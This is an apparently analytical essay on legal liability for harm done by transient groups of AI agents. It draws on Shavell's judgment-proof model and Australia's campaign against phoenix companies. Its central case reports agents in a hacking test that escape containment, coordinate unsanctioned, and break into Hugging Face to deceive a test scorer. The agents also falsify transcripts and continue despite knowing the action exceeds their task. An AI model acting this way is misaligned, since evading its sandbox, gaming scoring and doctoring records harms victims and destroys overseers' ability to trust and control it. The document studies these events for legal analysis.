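# Who answers for harm done by short-lived groups of AI agents: evidence from phoenix companies, shell networks and temporary joint ventures

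## How an organisation that disappears can defeat a claim

Someone who injures another person through carelessness or wrongdoing generally owes that person compensation, and the victim can sue for it. The same is true of a company, because a company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sue and be sued. But a company's owners can close it whenever they choose, share out what remains and open another the next day. Regulators, courts and creditors have decades of experience with organisations that disappear like this, sometimes by design and sometimes because their work is finished.

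AI agents raise the same difficulty. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as running code or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. A short-lived agent group is two or more such agents that coordinate for hours or days and then stop existing as a group. Agents have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a group has dissolved by the time an investigator arrives, the victim is in much the same position as a creditor of a company that has closed. Whether the remedies that work on companies would also work on agents depends on how similar the two cases are.

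### What a victim has to do

Closing a company lets its owners escape claims mainly because of limited liability, the rule that owners lose only what they put in and do not pay the company's remaining debts. The Digital Media Law Project's *Limited Liability* explains that under American law owners were once liable for harm done by their business even if they had no personal part in it, whereas a claimant who wins against a modern corporation can collect only from the business's own assets. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* notes that limited liability has been the prevailing rule for injury claims for more than a century, in the United States and elsewhere. Lawyers generally accept that it encourages excessive risk-taking, but tolerate this because it allows companies to be financed efficiently. That justification is easier to defend when the creditor is a bank,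 which can demand security or charge more interest, than when the creditor is a stranger run over by the company's lorry.

To get compensation, a victim has to identify who acted, show that this party caused the harm, and collect the money. An organisation that disappears can defeat any of these steps. Identification fails when the only trace is a name in a register, an empty office, or a director who turns out to be a stand-in. Proof fails when nobody has kept the files and the people who could explain them have moved on. The legal time limit for suing may also expire while the victim is still searching, and a victim with a modest claim may sensibly decide that the search would cost more than it could bring in. Collection fails when the owners took the money out before the judgment. American law partly addresses this last problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan mention in passing, in *Disappearing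 Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, that most states recognise a "trust fund" doctrine, under which the former shareholders of a dissolved corporation stay liable for its debts for a brief time.

### The arithmetic of a defendant who cannot pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate two kinds of escape that earlier writers had run together. A "disappearing defendant" never reaches court. A judgment-proof defendant does, but has too few assets to pay what the court could order. An organisation that closes early enough can be both at once, and a short formula shows the combined effect:

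expected payment = p × min(D, A)

Here D is the harm, A is the value of the assets the court can reach, and min(D, A) is the smaller of the two. The term p is the chance that a court holds the wrongdoer liable once the harm has happened. Difficulty in identifying the wrongdoer or proving the claim lowers p, and an emptied bank account lowers A.

Suppose an organisation with $50,000 causes $10 million of harm and has a 30 per cent chance of being sued and losing. Its expected payment is 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000, which is 0.15 per cent of the damage. The expected payment would be the same if the harm were $100 million. Even if perfect detective work raised the chance to 100 per cent, the expected payment would rise only to $50,000. If the chance stayed at 30 per cent but the claimant could collect from $10 million in assets, it would rise to $3 million. Because the expected payment is the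 chance of losing multiplied by the money available, a remedy that improves one achieves little while the other stays near zero.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how a cap on what injurers can pay affects their behaviour. In its main example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because the injurer loses $30,000 either way. People with little to lose therefore take up dangerous activities too often, and take too little care when they do. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because others would bear most of those losses.

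The shortfall in care can be calculated. If q(x) is the chance of an accident when the organisation spends x on care, the best level of care, counting everyone's losses, minimises x + q(x) × D. (Shavell's paper uses the letter p for this chance; the separate term for escaping liability follows Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan.) Under the usual assumption of diminishing returns, spending should continue until a further dollar cuts the chance of an accident by only 1/D, which is one in ten million in the example. An organisation that considers only its own costs minimises x + q(x) × p × min(D, A) instead, and stops when a further dollar cuts the chance by one in 15,000. A safeguard that cut the risk of the $10 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would be worth $400,000 to the public but $600 to the organisation. Shavell proves that when assets are low enough, the injurer takes no care at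 all.

The kind of liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, an injurer owes damages simply for causing the harm, whereas under a negligence rule it owes nothing if it took proper care, which gives it a stronger reason to take care. Shavell finds that injurers under a negligence rule begin to take full care even when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm. But real courts often let a careless defendant plead that the accident would have happened anyway, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that the advantage of the negligence rule can disappear or even reverse once their model includes that plea. The choice of rule makes no difference to the organisation with $50,000 if proper care costs more than $15,000, because it would lose money by taking that care under either rule.

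The paper also considers precautions, like lifeboats, that reduce the size of a disaster but not its chance. A poor defendant spends nothing on these, because once the damage exceeds everything the defendant owns, reducing it a little saves the defendant nothing. Defendants with middling assets, however, can take more care than they should when money spent on preventing accidents comes out of the same pot that would pay damages. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to damages if an accident happened, so the defendant bears only part of the expense. Defendants with very low assets still take too little care, and an organisation that plans to be empty when the claim arrives falls into this group.

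What can the law do about it? Shavell goes through the options and finds a weakness in each.

- Compulsory liability insurance makes the injurer pay for expected harm through the premium. It improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is; if not, a fully insured injurer may take less care than an uninsured one. Few will buy it unforced: for the injurer with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses that the injurer would never have paid.
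- A minimum level of assets keeps out those who could not pay. It also keeps out some who would gladly have paid for the harm they could expect to cause, though not for the worst case. Shavell (2005) returned to this requirement in a model of individuals, and expected many of the conclusions to carry over to firms.
- Liability for someone else, such as a parent company or an employer, reduces risk to the degree that this other party has money at stake and can control the injurer.
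- Direct safety regulation does not depend on the injurer's wealth, but it is only as good as the regulator's knowledge.
- Criminal penalties, above all prison, reach people who have no money to lose. They are expensive to impose.

### AI agents and how groups of them form

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian Government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes an agent as a language model with ordinary software around it, running in a loop. The model plans a step, and the software carries it out using the agent's tools, which might include a web browser, a set of files or a payment service. The result goes back to the model, which plans the next step, until the task is done.

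Every agent has a developer and an operator. The developer is the organisation that built the AI model inside the agent. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can switch it off, and may also be the developer. An operator can start many instances from one specification, each of which has its own working context and behaves as a separate agent. Agents can also start other agents. In commercial coding products, for example, a lead agent already splits a job into parts and starts a worker for each. The workers usually stop when the job ends, but Reid and colleagues also describe workers that carry on, unseen and unsupervised, after the agent that started them has stopped.

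Groups of agents usually exist to divide labour. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes up the result. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Shared technical standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents find and use one another's skills.

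A, B, C and D need not belong to the same owner. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, points out that a coordinating agent may select specialists built by other companies while the job is running. No human chose that combination, and the company that deployed the coordinator may not know which agents worked on its behalf. If nobody recorded what the agents passed to each other, a victim has almost no way to establish which one caused the harm.

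Such arrangements were still uncommon in the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted around mid-2026. Outside coding, few organisations had deliberately connected their agents. But agents also interact without anyone arranging it, through a shared calendar or codebase, and a firm that believes it is serving a customer may be dealing with the customer's agent.

The difficulty of finding one responsible party among many contributors predates AI agents. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands, because many officials contribute to a government decision and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, restated it for large organisations in general, in which "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency".

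For AI agents, the corresponding task is attribution, which means establishing which agent caused a harm and then which person or company was behind it. Reid and colleagues argue that the difficulty of attribution depends on how much governance the agents share, and they distinguish three settings.

In the simplest case, one organisation governs all the agents. It can decide what to log and can trace a failure if it prepared for one. The record may still have gaps, because each agent holds only its own part of the history, or the one bad step may be hard to pick out of a complete record. Better record-keeping helps with both problems, but not when the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable. In that case, Reid and colleagues see no alternative to attributing the harm to the participating agents together. The law has a comparable device for human groups, joint and several liability,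 which lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any one member. Tracing an agent to a person can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as several people's agents sharing one account.

In other settings, such as online marketplaces, several organisations share a set of rules. Each organisation logs only its own agents, and only within its own systems. Combining these logs later requires that every agent already had an identity all participants could check, and that the records were signed so nobody could alter them without detection.

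Finally, agents may meet on the open internet, where no common authority can issue identities to all of them. An agent that cheats one counterparty can therefore present itself to the next as someone else. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. Reid and colleagues take this as some evidence of fabricated identities.

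### Where agents differ from companies

Shavell's remedies depend on a defendant that a court can identify and that has something to lose. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it, and what matters is the operator's or developer's chance of being held liable (p) and the assets it has to pay with (A). This can help the victim if a large AI company ran the agents, because the company can afford to pay and the outcome depends only on p. If the operator was anonymous and worked from a rented server, both p and A may be close to zero. The operator can also be a limited liability company with no money.

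Agents are easier to start than companies. Forming a company requires a filing, a fee and a registered name, and an enforcement agency can stop a known offender at any of these steps. Starting an agent takes almost no money or effort, and for many agents no register exists. Owners who reopen a business under a new name usually want to keep the old customers, staff and equipment, which leave a trail between the two firms. A copied agent needs none of these because it is complete at once. Identical copies are also hard to tell apart after the event, and they share the same flaws. But copying can help investigators, because the specification an operator used to start a group may survive the group and allow them to restart it to see what it would do. They can't do this with a dissolved company.

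Agents also usually own nothing. Payment firms have begun to let them spend money (Mastercard's Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026), but the money belongs to the cardholder who authorised the purchase. The threat of losing a career, savings or liberty can deter a company director, but Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter something whose identity is transient. Any deterrent has to act on a person or company behind the agent, so tracing the agent's actions to them matters more than it does when the wrongdoer is a person.

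The difference with the least precedent is that a group of AI agents may have no founder. Somebody set up every company, including the fraudulent ones, and somebody usually profited from closing it. Tomašev and colleagues think capable groups of agents could form without a central organiser, as individual agents find one another and borrow skills. A victim of such a group might also find no agreement listing its members, and a court would have to decide who they were before it could order any of their operators to pay.

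## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them in a hacking test and had meant each to work alone, but they worked as a group that nobody had set up. OpenAI says it did not know what they had done until about a week later. Conditions for tracing the attack were unusually good because one company ran every agent and had kept records of what they did. Even so, Hugging Face could not name its attacker until OpenAI came forward.

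### How separate test runs became a group

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research prototype could hack. Cameron stresses in *The five-day gap* that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting risky hacking, to see the most they could do. Much of the press coverage left this out. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models, but the isolation failed.

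The problems in the test, ExploitGym, are based on real software flaws, and the experts who built it suspected that a few of the problems had no solution. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing power for a task that might be impossible.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board that OpenAI had not authorised. When the agent that had created the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a newer agent with a larger remaining budget, which then assigned jobs to the others. Handovers like this can allow a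 group to keep working after any one of its members stops.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack, though they did not all join at once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the agents' written reasoning and found that their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. The agents often noted that breaking into another company was outside their task, but most carried on. When a company does wrong, investigators can hope that an employee will talk, but only a handful of these agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

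### Five days without a name

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It contained the damage, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced its credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

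Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had logged more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that the company suspected one of the leading AI laboratories because the attack was so sophisticated. Cameron points out that such a suspicion doesn't establish who was responsible, and that a victim may have to decide what to tell clients, insurers and regulators before it has better evidence.

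The table's dates from 11 July onwards follow Forlini, who draws mainly on OpenAI's own report. The earlier dates are allegations from a lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet from the test environment. |
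| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents soon set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing the source. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert. |
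| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges this publicly. |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account. |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publish a 91-page analysis. |

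Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew. OpenAI reported that its monitoring tool and staff found the connection on 19 and 20 July. California later sued, and its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The accounts could both be true if Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack first and the internal alert then identified OpenAI's agents as the source. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

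The weeks before the attack are more sharply disputed. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI took its system offline during the events of 5 to 7 July because it had noticed the compromise, it restarted the tests knowing that its test environment had failed. That would not show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". What OpenAI knew is likely to matter in court, because some of the laws that claimants have invoked apply only to a defendant who acted knowingly.

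### What made attribution possible, and what hindered it

Hugging Face had thousands of traces of the attack on its own servers, but they did not identify OpenAI as the source. OpenAI made the attribution by searching its own records of what its agents had done, and published the result. It later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which METR called "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

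The discovery of a second set of break-ins depended even more on the operator. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its hacking tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. Until Anthropic told them, those two had no prospect of bringing a claim, however much money Anthropic had.

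Both operators were well-known companies with reputations to protect, and OpenAI came forward only after its victim had gone public. An operator who intended to rob Hugging Face would have had strong reasons to delete the transcripts and say nothing. Cameron adds that nobody has said how often leading models have crossed a boundary their developers thought was closed, or how many times the developers reported it.

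Even with a cooperative operator, the facts came out slowly and with errors. Hugging Face lost time because the commercial AI models it first used for forensic work blocked its requests. Their safety features could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

Early accounts also gave the impression that there were only one or two attackers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release about 15 states' demand for answers, described a single experimental model. City & State PA (2026), covering the same demand, described two models that had broken out. There were two models, but hundreds of agents running on them took part. OpenAI did not publicly describe the message board until 5 August, more than two weeks after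 accepting responsibility.

OpenAI initially said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce an acceptable answer to any problem within hours of making contact. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they needed to make their answers look honestly earned.

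The same effort at concealment damaged the evidence. Agents altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, which would be about 90 transcripts if that share applies to all 1,300. Because OpenAI knew which runs were its own, an altered transcript can still show whose agent it came from, but it is much weaker evidence of what that agent did.

OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier escapes that California and LASST regard as warnings. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. OpenAI also left out of its own report the instructions it had given the agents under test, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far those instructions encouraged what happened.

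There is therefore strong evidence of which company ran the agents, but weaker evidence of what each agent contributed. Researchers have begun to measure how well anyone can identify the agent at fault in a failed group task, but their experiments use complete records that no agent has tried to falsify.

### Hugging Face's choice and the problem of intent

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it chose not to sue, at least for now. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an Agence France-Presse report, quotes Delangue calling instead for policymakers to work out a legal framework for such attacks. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not sued. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and after the attack it admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives selected defenders access to its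 more capable security tools. It is not known whether these ties influenced the decision. The known damage was also limited, which reduces what a lawsuit could recover.

A claim would also have raised an unsettled legal question about intent. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and it allows victims to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil observed that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But an agent is not an employee, and Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The law can attribute intent to the people at OpenAI, but they had planned a test inside a closed environment.

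Cohen and colleagues, of the law firm Ballard Spahr, see a possible way round this. One provision of the Act covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and as a result "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor or claimant could argue that it was reckless to set a highly capable model to work on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and a limited connection to the outside. This would be difficult to argue because the access must still be intentional, and OpenAI maintains that the agents' behaviour was unintended.

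Both precedents they cite are weak because the access was deliberate, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep its agents contained. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man who released a program he had designed to spread to other people's machines. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him and caused more damage than he meant. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court found that the claimant had adequately alleged intent where a carmaker deliberately sent a remote software update that did unplanned damage to a vehicle.

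Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Calo thinks prosecutors would have to show that the company was substantially certain a crime would occur and went ahead anyway. A prosecution under English law would face a similar problem. The Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and Cameron thinks it is far from obvious who that person would be.

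A negligence claim would not require Hugging Face to prove intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss of a kind that courts compensate. Matthew Tokson, also a law professor, notes that some people would make AI companies strictly liable when an agent breaks out.

The attack has changed foreseeability more than any other part of a negligence claim. OpenAI could argue that nothing like it had happened before, but Calo warns that later defendants will not have that excuse. OpenAI weakened the excuse further by writing, in its first statement on the attack, that it expects such incidents to become more common. As a precedent, the attack will therefore do more to help the next victim prove foreseeability than to help Hugging Face.

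### The nonprofit's suit and the law on autonomous AI

LASST sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST was not the target of the attack, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. It argued that OpenAI's practice was unlawful because it broke the state's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. A claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must also have suffered an injury of its own. LASST points to the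 dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack.

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to answer the objection that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. The legislature passed the section as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

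This wording covers both the developer and the operator. OpenAI was both, so LASST did not have to choose between them. Where one company builds the model and another runs the agent, neither can avoid liability by blaming the AI, but the section does not determine which of them should pay, or how much.

Section 1714.46 removes one excuse but doesn't create liability where none existed. The claimant must still prove everything else that the underlying law requires, including that the defendant acted "knowingly" under the computer crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST argues that the company turned off the safeguards and then gave the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. What OpenAI noticed in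 May, June and early July could therefore decide the case. The parties may also dispute whether diverted staff time is a harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", which is the situation that section 1714.46 describes.

LASST is seeking injunctions and its legal fees, but not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If OpenAI is right that it did not know what its agents were doing in July, that order would not have stopped the attack, unless the court treated inadequate monitoring as wilful blindness. LASST also asks for a wider order against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, and that order could cover how OpenAI runs its tests.

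OpenAI's spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident", pointed to steps the company had taken in response, and said the suit was "completely without merit".

### California's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities on 16 November, also in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance (broadly, a condition that endangers or interferes with the community at large) and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing.

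Neither claim requires proof that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in, because both concern what the company did and said. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its controls were strict. On this view, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and talk of rogue AI is a distraction. These claims are simpler to argue than claims about the intentions of 700 agents, and the state could still pursue them even if nobody ever worked out what each agent did.

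The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the complaint, including intrusions at RubyGems, which distributes software components, and at Australian government websites, and a case in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The figure of 80 doesn't show how serious the typical case was, and some losses of control may have harmed nobody outside the company.

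California blames OpenAI for that uncertainty. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September, and the state complains that it received little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If this is accurate, OpenAI gave extensive records of one week to investigators it had invited and far less to the authority that could penalise it. An operator that holds all the evidence can decide whom to help with attribution and how much. Some operators may also hold less evidence than outsiders assume. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

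The state wants an order to end the alleged nuisance, an injunction, the surrender of any wrongful gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. The total would be $200,000 if it counted each of 80 losses of control, $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and could be far higher if it counted each person OpenAI allegedly misled. Only the last total seems likely to trouble a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction may matter more than the penalties.

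OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces, and pointed to the technical report it had published. It has also said it now monitors its agents more closely and isolates its test systems more strictly. Four nonprofits had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is dated 12 November and cites the Hugging Face attack in its opening paragraph.

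No ruling in LASST's suit or California's had been reported by early December 2026, and the allegations in both remain untested. None of the three suits seeks compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI could presumably afford to pay it, but Hugging Face would benefit only if it made a claim.

### One operator behind every agent

OpenAI was also a defendant that could not easily disappear. The agents' runs ended, but the company had offices, revenue, a public name and a large business to lose, so it could not have closed in July and reopened under another name in August to avoid the consequences. Its ability to pay is limited, however. The four nonprofits cite a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Even the richest developers could not pay a judgment for a loss that large.

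The attack on Hugging Face was far smaller than that, and every claimant knew whom to sue. One operator ran the agent that led the group, the agents that altered the records and the roughly 500 that exchanged messages but never joined the attack, so nobody had to establish which agent did what before naming a defendant.

If the 1,200 agents had instead belonged to 1,200 different operators, each operator would have held one part of the record and had a reason not to keep it. Hugging Face would have had to work out which 700 agents attacked it, using transcripts that some of the agents had falsified. A court would then have had to decide whether an operator whose agent had only passed on a useful message should also pay for the break-in.

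## Australia's campaign against phoenix companies

OpenAI was still trading under its own name when it found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The people behind a phoenix company, by contrast, try to ensure that by the time anyone demands payment, the company that owes the money has closed and a new one is carrying on its business. Australian governments have acted against such schemes since the 1970s, and the Phoenix Taskforce, set up in 2014, publishes how much money it recovers.

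### How a phoenix scheme works

A phoenix scheme starts with an ordinary company that stops paying some of its bills. Tax is the easiest to leave unpaid because the company already holds much of the money. It collects this money on the state's behalf by deducting income tax from wages and adding goods and services tax (GST) to its invoices. Pension contributions and suppliers' invoices may go unpaid too. Once the debts have grown, the people in control set up a second company and move the equipment, contracts and customers to it for much less than they are worth. They often appoint a stand-in as director of the old company so that investigators will question someone who knows little. Then they put the old company into liquidation, and a liquidator sells whatever is left and divides the proceeds among the creditors. Limited liability protects the owners from the rest of the debt.

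Suppose a building firm owes A$800,000 and has equipment and contracts worth A$200,000. In an honest liquidation, the creditors would share A$200,000, or 25 cents per dollar owed, less the liquidator's fees. If the owners first sell everything to their new company for A$20,000, the creditors share only that, or 2.5 cents per dollar. The new company starts with A$200,000 of assets and none of the debts, and can undercut competitors who pay their taxes.

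The Australian Taxation Office's *Cycle ends in jail time for illegal phoenix operators* (2021) describes three men who ran a phoenix scheme through six companies. The companies supplied workers to vineyards, fruit and vegetable growers and meat processors. They charged their customers GST and showed tax deductions on payslips, but passed neither to the tax office. Audits produced large tax bills, which the companies could not pay because the men kept emptying the accounts. Over 25 months, the men withdrew A$23.1 million in cash. They usually used the companies one after another, though some overlapped. They put forward employees and acquaintances as directors, at least three of whom were in Australia on student visas.

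A court sentenced the organiser to eight years in prison and the other two to five and four years. It also ordered the three to repay the A$4.6 million they had conspired to take from the state. The auditors had found the debts before the companies closed, so detection was not the main obstacle. In the formula for expected payment, p was fairly high, but A was close to zero while the state could claim only against the companies.

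### Why an honest restart looks similar

Closing a failed company and starting again in the same trade is legal. In City AM's *HMRC loses over £800m to small business ‘phoenixing’*, Dan Neidle, the founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, distinguishes a builder who goes bust and sets up another building company from someone who runs a scam by engineering the failure to escape creditors. In both cases, the public record shows an insolvent company followed by a new one with the same director in the same trade. The old director knows the customers and so may be the best buyer for the assets, and a fair sale can raise more for creditors than auctioning the machines one by one.

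The difference is in the price and the intention, and a company register records neither. An official of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the company regulator, told a senator that phoenix activity had no specific definition and that transfers of assets between companies were very difficult to track, according to a record from the Parliament of Australia.

Repeated insolvencies are better evidence of phoenix activity than any single one. The taskforce once narrowed a list of 110 suspects to the 22 it considered most dangerous, and those 22 accounted for 1,120 insolvencies, an average of about 51 each. Honest bad luck does not explain that many failures. But an agency that waits for a pattern leaves the creditors of the first few companies unpaid.

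Acting sooner also has a drawback, because people who buy or lend to struggling businesses need to know that their deals will stand. The UK government's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms Consultation* (2026) reports that respondents to a 2018 consultation opposed radical new powers to cancel such deals because the powers might damage the market for rescuing companies.

### What the Phoenix Taskforce recovered

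The taskforce was set up to let agencies share information that a secrecy rule had kept apart. A tax officer who disclosed a taxpayer's information to another agency generally committed an offence, so a forum of agencies that had met since 2011 could share little about particular suspects. The government lifted the restriction for taskforce members in November 2014. In its 2018–19 audit of the taskforce, the Australian National Audit Office counted two disclosures by the tax office in 2014–15 and 687 in 2017–18. One disclosure covered as many as 4,412 companies and trusts linked to 110 people, so an agency that kept a file on each entity rather than each person would have had about 40 times as many files to search.

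The Australian Taxation Office, which leads the taskforce, reports that by 31 December 2024 audits and reviews of illegal phoenix activity had established that taxpayers owed more than A$2.49 billion, and had returned more than A$1.10 billion to the public. The office had therefore collected about 44 per cent of the amount owed. Creditors could expect far less from an empty company, but the figure covers only the cases the office chose to pursue.

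The audit office's figures for the main tax office team working on phoenix cases show a steep early improvement:

| Year | Audits and reviews | Liabilities raised (A$ million) | Cash collected (A$ million) | Cash as a share of liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 226 | 109.7 | 17 | 15% |
| 2015–16 | 174 | 187.4 | 41 | 22% |
| 2016–17 | 341 | 250.0 | 104 | 42% |
| 2017–18 | 340 | 274.6 | 190 | 69% |

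The last column is only a rough guide, because cash collected in one year may pay a bill from an earlier one. Over longer periods the share has barely changed, from 45 per cent of everything billed by June 2021 to 44 per cent by December 2024. The early rise coincided with the growth in information-sharing. In 2020 and 2021 Australia introduced a law against transferring assets for less than they are worth and identity numbers for directors, but neither has visibly increased the share collected. They may still have deterred schemes, but these figures don't measure deterrence.

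In 2023–24 the tax office received more than 3,400 referrals of suspected phoenix activity, completed over 2,600 audits and reviews, and collected more than A$99 million in cash. Dividing audits by referrals does not give the share of referrals that led to an audit, because an audit may follow from the office's own data or from a tip in an earlier year. The annual counts are also hard to compare. In 2017–18 the office collected A$190 million from 340 audits and reviews, so by 2023–24 it was probably either taking on much smaller cases or counting them differently.

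The audit office traced what happened to the 1,175 referrals from 2017–18. The tax office had recorded a clear decision on 227 of them. It dropped 201 because it saw no phoenix risk or too little to justify action, and pursued the other 26, some of which it was already handling. In 2017, the tax office estimated that there were more than 33,000 potential phoenix operators, roughly 100 for every audit or review it completed that year.

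The best estimate of the total damage dates from 2018, when the accounting firm PwC put the direct cost of potential illegal phoenix activity in 2015–16 at between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion. About A$1.66 billion of this fell on government, and most of the rest on other businesses. The A$1.10 billion that the taskforce collected over about ten years is less than the government's estimated loss in that one year. The range for 2012–13 was almost the same, A$2.81 billion to A$5.51 billion, so PwC's figures show no clear decline in the taskforce's first years.

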